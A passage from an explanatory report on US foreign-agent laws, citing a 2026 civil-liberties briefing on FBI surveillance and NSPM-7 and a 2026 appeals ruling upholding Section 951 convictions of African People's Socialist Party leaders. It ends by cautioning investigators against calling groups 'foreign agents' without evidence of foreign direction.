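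Older abuses help explain the reaction. Defending Rights & Dissent's *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes how the FBI investigated opponents of American military aid to El Salvador as international terrorists in the 1980s. The briefing mainly criticizes NSPM-7, which the group says treats left-wing speech as a precursor to terrorism.

Sincere activists can still break these laws if they work with a foreign government. The Militant's *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026) reports that on August 5, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of four activists for conspiring to act as Russian agents. Three of them were leaders of the African People's Socialist Party and its affiliates. The 2024 trial had ended in acquittals on the separate charge of being unregistered agents. The party had existed for decades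 before the alleged conspiracy, and the prosecution relied on its leaders' dealings with Aleksandr Ionov, a Russian who prosecutors said worked with Russian intelligence. The Militant, a socialist weekly, calls the ruling a blow to constitutional rights and describes it as a FARA case, although the charges were based on Section 951.

Because of these laws, calling an American group a "foreign agent" can amount to accusing it of a crime. An investigator who has found only shared opinions, or a foreign donor who gave no instructions, should describe those facts without using the term.
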